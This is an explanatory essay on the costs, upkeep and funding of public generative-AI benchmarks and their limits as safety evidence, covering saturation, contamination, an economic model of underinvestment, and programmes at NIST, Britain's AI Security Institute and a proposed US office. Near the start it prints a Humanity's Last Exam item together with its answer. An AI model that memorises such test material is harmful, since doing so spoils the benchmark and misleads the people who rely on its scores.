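# Paying for and maintaining public benchmarks of generative AI, and their limits as safety measures

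## What benchmarks are, how they are made and where they enter safety decisions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Public benchmarks of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) cover subjects from graduate mathematics to hate speech. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, sometimes as evidence that the release is safe. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) defines a dataset and a metric as a benchmark only once a community of researchers has adopted them as a shared basis for comparison. A benchmark is therefore most useful when many people rely on it, and someone has to maintain it for all of them.

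### An item, a scoring rule and a leaderboard row

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 questions, for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. One item in the exam describes a small paired bone in hummingbirds, embedded in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches, and asks how many paired tendons it supports. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents that reuses the exam, prints the item with its answer, 6, and its scoring rule, an exact match. A model gets the point only if it answers 6, so it gets no credit for answering 5 or for writing a knowledgeable paragraph on bird anatomy that ends with the wrong number.

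A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by score. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), in the version of April 1, 2025, one row gives DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, rank 4 and a score of 8.57 ±1.13. The model answered about 8.6% of the text-only questions correctly, and the margin means that its underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 7.4% to 9.7%. Seven models share rank 4, with scores from 6.58 to 8.61, because their margins overlap. Anyone who skips the margins will see an order among those seven that the test can't establish. (The row is history. Current models score far higher.)

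### How a score can mislead

Suppose a hospital group writes 100 multiple-choice questions to check whether models recommend safe drug doses.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores cluster so near its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. If the five leading models all score 98 or 99, a hospital can't use the benchmark to choose among them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where scores bunch together well below the ceiling and a technical advance may spread them out again.

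Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants, in a model's training data. For example, a nurse could post the dose questions and answers on a forum, a developer's web crawler could collect the post, and the next model could reproduce the answers. This happens easily, since items are sometimes published in full. The hummingbird item and its answer are now in the appendix of a public paper.

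Gaming a benchmark means raising a score by methods that do not improve the ability or safety the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, a developer might notice that the lowest dose offered is usually the correct answer and train its model to pick the lowest dose.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If every question on the hospital's test states the patient's weight, a model with a perfect score may still fail to ask for the weight when a nurse leaves it out. Weak construct validity is common. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that many rely on unclear definitions or weak analysis and only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

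### What the makers pay for at the start

The makers of a benchmark first define the ability or behaviour they want to measure and explain why the chosen tasks stand for it. This takes little work for arithmetic but can take a great deal for anything contested. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes interviews with five safety-benchmark developers, one of whom had worked on a mental health benchmark. Even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and getting them to agree took training sessions, long group discussions and several rounds of labelling.

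Then someone has to write the items. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, competing for a prize pool of $500,000. The prizes come to $200 for each question in the final set, not counting staff time.

Experts who write very hard questions get some of the answers wrong, so checking is a separate expense. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers ran a bug bounty, a scheme in which outsiders report mistakes, and removed the confirmed errors. According to Scale AI's page on the exam, they also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it. A person then audited these questions and cut those whose answers were easy to find online.

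The last up-front cost is measuring how well people do on the benchmark. A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what a specialist would score and what guessing would score (25% on a test with four options per question). The 46 quality criteria of Reuel and colleagues include reporting both figures. The makers pay to measure human performance once for a given set of items, and again for new items.

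*What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), Stanford HAI's policy summary of the *BetterBench* work, reports that most of the 24 benchmarks assessed scored highest on design and lowest on implementation, which includes basics such as working evaluation code.

### What they pay for again and again

Each new model has to be tested on a benchmark, and testing has become expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of benchmarking was rising even as the cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell, because people want better models, which are larger and reason for longer. Running some models once on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, cost thousands of dollars. Small academic groups struggle to pay that for many models at once, which has given private firms such as Artificial Analysis a role.

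Errors also keep turning up after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for coding agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work. Before release, its makers checked the tasks through human review, automated audits and deliberate attempts to exploit them. Within months, its issue trackers held more than 50 open defect reports. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues then audited all the tasks and found faults in 28 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the grading code. For example, one task failed any agent that changed a single byte of a database file, although the instructions did not forbid this. Other tasks had broken because a software package or website had changed since release, and some gave agents too little memory, disk space or time.

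After the repairs, one leading agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, gained more than 10 percentage points and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. The overall order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new versions (1 would mean an identical order). A buyer choosing between agents therefore lost little by using the faulty version, but its scores were misleading for anyone who wanted to know how many of the tasks an agent could do.

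Replacing items is the recurring cost most closely tied to progress in AI. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the exam in which the organisers swapped some easy questions for harder ones that they had held back. Such reserves run out, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that refilling them gets steadily more expensive. It treats the cost of writing an item that still separates the best AI models as dependent on how capable those models are. The paper assumes that each further gain in ability adds more to the cost of a new item than the last gain did. It supports this assumption by arguing that few people can write such items and that training more of them takes years.

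Finally, a benchmark needs to be retired. This costs almost nothing, but makers often neglect it. Software libraries have version numbers and notices that warn users against using old releases. Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no equivalent, so people keep citing them long after the conditions that made them valid have changed.

Benchmark makers know all this but mostly don't act on it. Of the five developers in that study, only one regularly updated his benchmark. He expected every published question to leak into training data, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date and treated benchmark-making as a recurring cost. The other four had made no updates and planned none. The study can't show how common this is, because it covered only five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts. But their reasons are believable. Updates take time and money,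 and one developer who had meant to maintain his benchmark gave up because he couldn't tell whether anyone was using it.

### From speech recognition to language models

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, traces modern benchmarks to DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted to know what its funding was achieving. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings that were new to them, the most accurate would win the grant, and all would share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first round in 1987. A statistical model from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University, then won the following year's larger contest decisively.

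Accounts differ on what this had to do with the "AI winter", the long slump in funding for the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, the supposedly smarter system's poor results helped bring on the winter. According to the 2024 history, funding had already collapsed, and DARPA used the benchmark to fund research again without having to trust researchers' promises. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, also places the start of the programme in the middle of a funding winter. That order seems more likely. It also explains why the method caught on, since funders could now plot progress on a chart. Researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon running their own tests every hour.

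ImageNet brought to image recognition the kind of shared contest that DARPA had run for speech. Some 49,000 online workers labelled its photographs, and in a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network won by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's models. Older image tests became too easy. Researchers regard MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, as solved, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that accuracy on it has reached about 99.87%.

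Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, explains why. According to statistical theory, test questions should be kept secret. Researchers instead put them on the internet and competed over them for years, which should have made the results worthless. The exact scores were fragile and changed even between similar datasets, but the rankings of models were stable. When researchers built ImageNot, a noisy dataset that matched ImageNet only in size, the main image models of the period ranked in the same order on it.

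Hardt doubts that benchmarks will work as well for language models. These models train on huge crawls of the web, so an evaluator doesn't know which of them have already trained on something like the test, and a weaker model may score higher because it had more relevant training. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. Popular language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. Grading is also difficult when the models are more capable than the graders. According to Quanta's summary, Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

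### Capability, behaviour and safety decisions

The hummingbird item belongs to a capability benchmark, which measures what a model can do. Li and colleagues define a safety benchmark as a standardised test of a system's propensity for unsafe behaviour, such as producing misinformation or hate speech. A high score for refusing dangerous requests is reassuring, but a high score on a capability benchmark can be a reason to worry about a model if the benchmark tests a skill such as practical virology.

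Developers use tests of both ability and compliance as safety evidence because misuse requires both. A model that can't explain how to grow a pathogen can't help a terrorist grow one, even if it complies with every request. Once a model can explain it, its developer has to show that the model reliably refuses or that another safeguard stops the request. As models improve, more of the safety case therefore depends on behaviour, which is harder to test. Ideas of harm also change, unlike the answer to a question about hummingbird anatomy. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, a risk that an older set of questions would probably miss.

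Capability scores matter most in the risk thresholds that developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) set for themselves. Each threshold is an ability that would call for stronger safeguards, and the developer reports its tests in a system card, a document published alongside the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes evaluation in this role as an early warning, which should come before a model reaches the dangerous ability. The results then inform decisions to release a model, widen its use or withdraw it.

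Suppose the threshold is giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer asks the model questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A score far below an expert's suggests that the model is still some way from the threshold. A score that matches an expert's is much less conclusive, and the developer needs other evidence, such as trials with real novices. A saturated capability benchmark can therefore no longer rule a danger out. Thresholds also depend on absolute scores, which proved fragile in Hardt's account and in the Terminal-Bench repairs.

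Published safety benchmarks may matter less inside companies than their prominence suggests. The industry developers in Li and colleagues' study relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, rather than on these benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems.

The EU AI Act gives benchmarks a formal role. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model can count as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities are high enough, and benchmarks are one of the tools for judging this. As passed in 2024, the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meets this standard. Article 55 then requires providers to evaluate such models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. El Filali and Bedar observe that the Act gives little detail on what an evaluation should contain, which leaves providers to work it out. Naming particular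 tests would also carry a risk, because regulators often cannot update a fixed list as fast as the benchmarks on it become outdated, as Akhtar and Reuel warn.

Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has drafted guidance, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST has started that uses withheld questions.

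There are four main views on paying for this work. Some people want governments to pay, some prefer nonprofits and foundations, and some want the AI companies to pay. Others doubt that the money is well spent and want decisions to depend less on benchmarks. Their disagreement is largely about how quickly benchmarks stop being useful, whether secrecy protects them and whether rules can limit gaming.

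## The case for public money: benchmarks as a public good that wears out

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and its maker can't easily exclude those who don't pay. A published benchmark is a public good because a regulator, a hospital and a rival laboratory can all run the same test without paying its makers. Markets usually supply too little of such goods, because whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit. Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang apply this reasoning to AI in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They add that benchmarks wear out faster when AI improves faster, so the shortfall grows as more decisions depend on the results. They want governments to fund AI tests as they already fund official standards of measurement.

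### How a benchmark stops telling models apart

Esposito and Zhang start with what a score is made of. Write s for a model's score and q for its true quality, which nobody can observe directly. Then

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is bias, a predictable gap between score and quality, such as the boost a model gets from leaked questions. The term ε (epsilon) is random noise. B is what the paper calls validity, and it works as a measure of precision: the higher B is, the less the noise matters. (This is narrower than construct validity, since a precise test can still measure the wrong thing.)

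Suppose two models have true qualities of 80 and 84, and the noise is typically about 2 points when B is 1. The better model will usually score higher. If B falls to 0.25, the typical noise grows to 8 points, and the worse model could easily score higher. On a saturated benchmark, the scores bunch up instead of scattering, but it is similarly hard to tell which model is better.

B is a sum over all the items in the benchmark, and each item contributes

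ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

The weight ω (omega) is how much the item counts, θ (theta) is its difficulty, and c is the capability of the frontier models. The function φ (phi) is shaped like a hill and peaks where difficulty equals capability. An item can't separate the leading models if it is so easy that they all get it right or so hard that they all get it wrong. Exposure, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. An item of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.6 keeps 40% of its power.

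There is good evidence that tasks of middling difficulty are the most useful for ranking models. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, starts from the standard result in testing theory that the information an item gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. A task with even odds is therefore about five times as informative as one with a 95% success rate. Ndzomga then ranked agents using only the tasks that earlier agents had solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and left the rankings largely intact. One benchmark, SciCode, had only four of its 65 tasks in that range, too few for the method to work. The selected tasks were of middling difficulty for agents in general, so a benchmark needs harder ones to separate the two or three best models.

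The model also has an equation for wear:

next year's B = (1 − δ) × this year's B + A

A benchmark loses a share δ (delta) of its value each year, and new items and repairs add back an amount A. Without upkeep, a hypothetical benchmark that starts at 100 units and loses 30% a year falls to 70 after one year, 49 after two and 34 after three. To hold it at 100, its maintainers have to add 30 units a year (A = 30). If AI progress speeds up and the loss doubles to 60%, they have to add 60 units a year, and each unit costs more because the new items must be harder. A one-off grant to build a benchmark therefore buys much less than it seems to.

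### Why a private producer spends too little

Someone acting for society as a whole would keep spending on a benchmark until the last dollar produced one dollar of value. A private producer who captures only a share α (alpha) of the value would stop earlier, when its share of the value from the last dollar had fallen to one dollar.

Suppose that spending I million dollars creates 20√I million dollars of value. The next dollar then adds 10/√I dollars of value, which falls to one dollar at I = 100. Society does best by spending $100 million, which creates $200 million of value. A company that captures one fifth of the value receives 4√I million dollars, so the next dollar brings it 2/√I dollars. That falls to one dollar at I = 4, so the company spends $4 million and receives $8 million. If it spent the full $100 million, it would receive $40 million and lose $60 million. Spending $4 million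 is sensible for the company, but it leaves society with a net gain of $36 million, which is $64 million less than it could be.

| Share captured (α) | Producer spends | Value created | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $200m | $100m |
| 1/2 | $25m | $100m | $75m |
| 1/5 | $4m | $40m | $36m |
| 1/10 | $1m | $20m | $19m |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed curves. If the value were 100 × ln(1 + I) instead, the best level of spending would be almost the same, $99 million, but the company with a one-fifth share would spend $19 million. The gap can vanish if value jumps once spending reaches a threshold. Suppose a benchmark is worth nothing until someone has spent $3 million on it, and $20 million after that. A producer with a one-fifth share would get $4 million, so it would pay the whole $3 million. If the benchmark cost $5 million, the same producer wouldn't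 build it.

The underinvestment result follows from assuming that α is below 1. This assumption is easy to accept, since no maker of a widely used test collects everything it is worth to regulators, buyers and researchers. But Esposito and Zhang list the value of α as an open question, so a finance ministry can't use their model to work out whether the shortfall is 10% or 96%.

Makers also have ways of raising α. One is to publish a free leaderboard and hold back the detail. According to *The Price of Progress*, private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis share some information but keep the rest, including benchmark costs and historical prices, hidden or hard to access. This helps pay for testing, but the public gets less information. A company can also profit by steering a test towards its own models' strengths, which Esposito and Zhang treat as a separate market failure.

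Even a large gap wouldn't prove that governments should fill it. The model compares one profit-seeking producer with one ideal planner, who never picks the wrong benchmark or keeps funding one that has worn out. It leaves out foundations, universities and industry levies. The argument does show that the money has to come from somebody who doesn't expect to earn it back. Esposito and Zhang prefer public institutes modelled on America's NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test. They also call for a "benchmark observatory" to track how items age and who writes them. The observatory would be useful whoever pays, because it could supply some of the numbers that the model lacks.

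### What expert labour costs

The prediction that costs will grow rests on the assumption that harder items cost increasingly more to write. Esposito and Zhang think a hard item needs deep knowledge of a field, judgement that nobody can reduce to rules, an answer that experts can defend even where they disagree, and a sense of how AI models fail. They argue that ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group will mostly write items that are too easy to be useful.

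Esposito and Zhang's evidence is wage data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on these tasks than in their main jobs. People doing the most difficult work with the scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. A large difference remained after further adjustment for how long each task took.

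micro1 has an interest in this conclusion. Its own page for *The Benchmark Ceiling* lists Esposito as the company's chief economist, and a public programme to hire elite evaluators would be buying the kind of labour that micro1 supplies. The paper's claim that this work won't be automated away draws on a companion theory by Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, whose authors include micro1's founder and chief executive. None of this makes the wage figures wrong. It is a reason to want the same pattern from a source with nothing to sell.

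The figures are also not enough to support the argument. They cover AI training and evaluation tasks in general, and writing benchmark items is a small and unusual part of that work. They compare easy and hard tasks over one period, whereas the theory is about how costs change as models improve. The premium is also too small to make evaluation unaffordable. If a lawyer earns $100 an hour in an ordinary job and gets no premium for easy tasks, a 28-point difference means $128 an hour for the hardest ones.

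The number of hours matters more than the hourly rate. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, offers rare evidence of this. Its organisers had a language model answer each draft question and graded the answer against a checklist. If the model met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the question's author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. If each attempt takes half an hour, one question needs 15 hours of work, which costs $1,920 at $128 an hour. The scarcity premium accounts for only $420 of that. As models improve, the number of attempts will presumably go up. So Esposito and Zhang may well be right about rising costs, but the reason would be the extra hours, which their wage data can't show.

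### Whether AI can write the questions

If AI models can write good items, the cost of new ones might fall even as the models improve. Several 2026 projects have tried this and easily produced many items. For *BenchBench* (2026), six models wrote 16,669 items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's minds, and 14,893 of them passed filtering.

The quality of model-written test questions depends on their format. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that writes questions to match school curricula. With about a dozen fixed rules, two frontier models produced multiple-choice questions that met the required standard at least 98% of the time. Fill-in-the-blank questions were much harder, and every model measured on both formats did worse on them even after the developers had gone through four rounds of changes and ended up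 with 42 rules. Even at school level, the models struggled to decide exactly which answers deserve credit. Rules that stopped a model from including wrong answers in the answer key made it leave out right ones, and vice versa.

Benchmark makers need questions that are hard for AI models, and they can find them by running the models instead of predicting difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how hard the questions in a large reading and writing test were. All the models had trouble recognising the hard ones, and the newer GPT 5.4 in particular tended to rate questions as easier than they were. That is a serious problem for anyone writing exams for students, but less of an obstacle for benchmark makers.

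*ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, was built this way. Its developers had AI agents write 200 multiple-choice questions and kept the 100 that the tested models most often got wrong. The method is cheap, but it also tends to keep questions with errors in the answer key. If 10 of the 200 questions had such errors, good models would be marked wrong on nearly all of them. Most of the 10 would then be kept, and the error rate would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. A person or program that can solve the remaining questions has to check them.

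*SPM-Bench* (2026), which covers a specialised kind of microscopy at PhD level, also used AI to check its questions. Four leading models rated a sample of 200 automatically written questions at 4.08 out of 5 on average, which the paper calls strong evidence of near-expert quality. The evidence is weaker than that, because the raters are among the models that such a benchmark would be used to test. Where they share a misconception with the question's writer, they will approve the wrong answer. Their average ratings also varied considerably, from 3.86 for GPT-5.5 to 4.74 for Qwen 3.6 Max.

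Another way to avoid paying experts to write items is to reuse work they have already done. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on the AI platform Hugging Face, describes several benchmarks that do this. MLE-Bench consists of 75 past machine-learning competitions, which come with their own scoring. ResearchGym gives an agent the problem from a published paper, but not the paper's method, and asks it to beat the baselines. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers from scratch. The hard thinking in these papers had already been done and paid for as ordinary research, though PaperBench still needed a marking scheme with 8,316 separate criteria.

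The claim that only elite humans can produce hard items is too strong. Where a program can check the answer, as with code, calculation or a competition score, AI models and reused research can supply much of what is needed. The claim is more convincing where the right answer depends on expert judgement. A program could not have replaced the psychiatrists who had to debate what counted as harm before they agreed on a definition. Tests of safe behaviour include many such questions, so the case for using public funds to pay scarce experts is stronger for these tests than for tests of mathematics or programming.

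### What it costs to run the tests

Reusing real research also moves the expense from writing the test to running it, because an agent needs hours to reproduce a paper and someone has to pay for the computing.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025, though the data for software engineering were too thin to rule out no fall at all. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model was currently best rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and evaluators who want to know about the newest models have to pay that rising cost. Both trends can hold at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times more than before.

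Those figures leave out agent benchmarks, which cost more because each task takes many steps. One full run of PaperBench costs about $9,500, according to the Hugging Face article. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks. Its cheapest benchmark averaged $13 a run, but the team skipped one model on a web-browsing test because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

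Even question-and-answer tests have become expensive to run on the newest models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that a single run of Humanity's Last Exam on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200, the most it had recorded for any model. The firm's full set of ten tests cost $9,940 for that model and $4,970 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. Competition can lower the price. By September, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Astra still cost about 60% more per task than OpenAI's previous model.

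Most of these figures are for running each test once, which isn't enough for a reliable result. On one customer-service benchmark mentioned in the Hugging Face article, the success rate dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when results had to be consistent over eight runs. Running the $40,000 exercise eight times would cost about $320,000.

Cheap testing is also a safety problem because it tends to underestimate what models can do. In March 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published results suggesting that modest limits on computing make models look less capable at cyberattack tasks than they are. A tester who runs out of money early may therefore report that a model can't do something when it can.

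Researchers have cut the computing needed to run older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. The savings are smaller for agent benchmarks, a factor of about two to three and a half with Ndzomga's method, because these start with far fewer tasks and every task is long. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stopping the run there. Ndzomga also found that the reduced sets of tasks ranked agents well but were much worse at predicting their actual scores, particularly for agents built on unfamiliar software. A ranking is enough for a company choosing a coding assistant, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the score itself, and so may have to pay for the full test.

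Developers of frontier models can afford to run benchmarks more easily than independent evaluators can. The Hugging Face article puts the training cost of a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so a PaperBench run adds at most about 0.02% to that cost. For a university group, the same run may be unaffordable. The rising price of running tests is therefore a weak argument for subsidising evaluation in general, but a much better one for subsidising independent evaluators, who would otherwise have to rely on developers' claims.

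It is also an argument for sharing results. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because earlier results were published as a single number that nobody else could build on. Full records of each run would themselves be a public good. The Hugging Face article, which promotes a common format for such records, predicts that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This looks too optimistic, since using each result twice halves the bill and Ndzomga's filter does about as well by itself. But the savings from sharing and from shortening multiply, and sharing doesn't make the test less thorough.

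### Upkeep that nobody pays for

If Esposito and Zhang are right, we should expect benchmark makers to put their effort into the parts that bring them credit and neglect the parts that mainly help other people. The Stanford review of 24 benchmarks found something close to this. Its reviewers gave 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it and 5 for mentioning it without meeting it. Stanford HAI's summary reports that benchmarks for large general-purpose models averaged 10.6 on design but only 5.5 on implementation, the practical work of making a benchmark usable by others. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their original results, and four had scripts for only some of those results.

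MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was widely used but had the lowest usability score of all 24 benchmarks, at 5.0. Developers quoted MMLU results when they introduced GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, and Britain's institute included the test in its evaluation framework. Apparently none of the many organisations that relied on MMLU saw its upkeep as their job, as one would expect with a public good. But this is a single case, and the review didn't measure what anyone had spent.

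Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, however. Many of the missing features cost very little, such as code documentation and a named contact, which the summary mentions. When makers skip even these, the more likely reason is that researchers can publish a new benchmark but gain almost nothing from maintaining an old one. A government that only gave more grants for building benchmarks could end up with more neglected ones. It would do better to withhold part of each grant until the code runs on someone else's machine, and to pay separately each year for repairs and new items.

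## Governments as funders and operators of benchmarks

A government that funds benchmarks can commission tests from outside groups, run its own tests on data that nobody else has, or set standards for how others test. Commissioning tests takes money and a few staff who know what to ask for. Running them also takes computing power, secure storage and developers who will let the government use their models. Setting standards costs less but doesn't produce any scores.

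### Commissioning tests from outside groups

In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a federal office called TELOS (Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science) that would commission benchmarks rather than build them itself. Its staff would choose important problems that companies and universities neglect, pay outside experts to develop and maintain tests for them, and host public leaderboards under the government's name. Researchers could bid for advertised contracts or propose their own ideas. The office could also support existing benchmarks that no institution supports.

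IFP's main example is drug development, where nearly 90% of promising drugs fail. Companies keep their own records of past trials and have little reason to pool them. TELOS could pay a consortium to assemble anonymised records. TELOS would then launch a benchmark that tests how well models predict, from early data, whether a drug will succeed in Phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval.

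The TELOS pilot proposed by IFP would last 12 months, cost $50 million and sit inside an existing agency such as NIST. About ten programme managers would spend the first three months choosing five problems, with help from other agencies and outside experts. Each benchmark would get $5 million, and the other $25 million would pay for staff, workshops and expert contributions. As an example of what ambitious tests cost, IFP cites TheAgentCompany, a benchmark for AI agents that took 3,000 hours of labour worth nearly $1 million. That is more than $300 an hour, which seems high. Even so, the budget for each TELOS benchmark would be about five times as large.

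This should leave room for maintenance, but the budget has no separate line for it and ends with the pilot. If each benchmark lost 30% of its value a year, and replacing the lost part cost as much as building it had, maintaining all five would cost $7.5 million a year. IFP would judge the pilot by whether the office commissions five benchmarks, whether leading developers adopt them and whether scores start to improve. The pilot could meet all three criteria even if its benchmarks were no longer useful a year later.

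IFP wants developers to aim at the tests. It cites FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no model scored above 2% when the benchmark launched in 2024. A few months later the best score was 25%. IFP takes this as evidence that a popular benchmark speeds up research, but every gain also brought FrontierMath closer to saturation. Faster saturation is worth accepting in drug discovery, where the goal is better predictions. Aiming at the test works less well for safety, because a regulator needs to know how a model behaves when its developer hasn't trained it for the test.

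The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, proposed a benchmarking hub inside NIST or another agency in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Its *Benchmarks Matter* summarises the submission. Experts at the hub would keep a portfolio of important benchmarks, coordinate testing across government and write regular reports for policymakers. Outside organisations would do much of the benchmarking with a mix of public and private money, as they already do research for the National Science Foundation and DARPA. The foundation also wants the United States to lead the international bodies that write AI standards instead of adapting to other countries' rules.

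The foundation makes benchmarks, so it would be an obvious candidate for some of this money. But its proposal does fill a gap in TELOS, which would buy tests and publish rankings. An official deciding whether a model is dangerous also needs someone to explain what a score means and when to stop trusting it, and the hub's staff would do that permanently.

The EU already commissions some tests. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, including evaluations of whether models could assist with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That sum would pay for two benchmarks at TELOS's prices.

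### Running tests on withheld data

NIST has started to run tests itself. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. According to NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations each submit an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it. In return, each organisation learns how leading models perform on its task without having to run the tests. This may spare NIST much of the cost of expert-written items, because the people with the expertise also want the results.

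Developers volunteer their models, and NIST's *FAQs* explain that AITE accepts any model that works with its programming interface and meets the evaluation rules. NIST treats both the models and the data as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not classified. It tests models in the order they arrive.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first tests, all of which give a model text and an image and ask for a written answer:

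| Subject | Trials | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Curating variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

NIST keeps the questions private but plans a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, the organisation that submitted it, the dataset, task, score and margin of uncertainty. It also promises a general summary at least once a year. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how NIST reached a score without learning the answers.

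AITE is still very small. It began with results from a single model, an open-source one that appears only as "Example Model 1", and in its first phase NIST will add very few more. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests but gives no dates. NIST also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. None of the opening tests measures a dangerous ability or a model's willingness to misbehave. (The public safety test is about helping emergency crews.)

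Relying on voluntary submissions is also likely to bias the leaderboard. Since NIST publishes every submission with the submitter's name, a developer that expects a poor score has a good reason not to submit. The models on the leaderboard may therefore be better than those people use. Testing models in the order they arrive is fair to developers, but it could leave a risky new model waiting behind several harmless ones.

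Britain's AI Security Institute concentrates on frontier models. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute and its partners maintain the Inspect framework and Inspect Evals, a public collection of well-known benchmarks that contributors have rewritten to run in Inspect. Benchmark developers tend to skip this kind of upkeep, as the missing scripts in Stanford's review showed. Upkeep can't make a saturated benchmark informative again, but the software remains useful after the questions become too easy. For a government with little money, maintaining shared software may be a better investment than paying for another set of questions.

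### Setting standards for how others test

Good standards also stay useful longer than test questions. A rule that developers must report margins of error still works after questions leak into training data or become too easy for newer models. Standards can address faults that new questions don't fix, such as missing human scores or unrecorded test settings.

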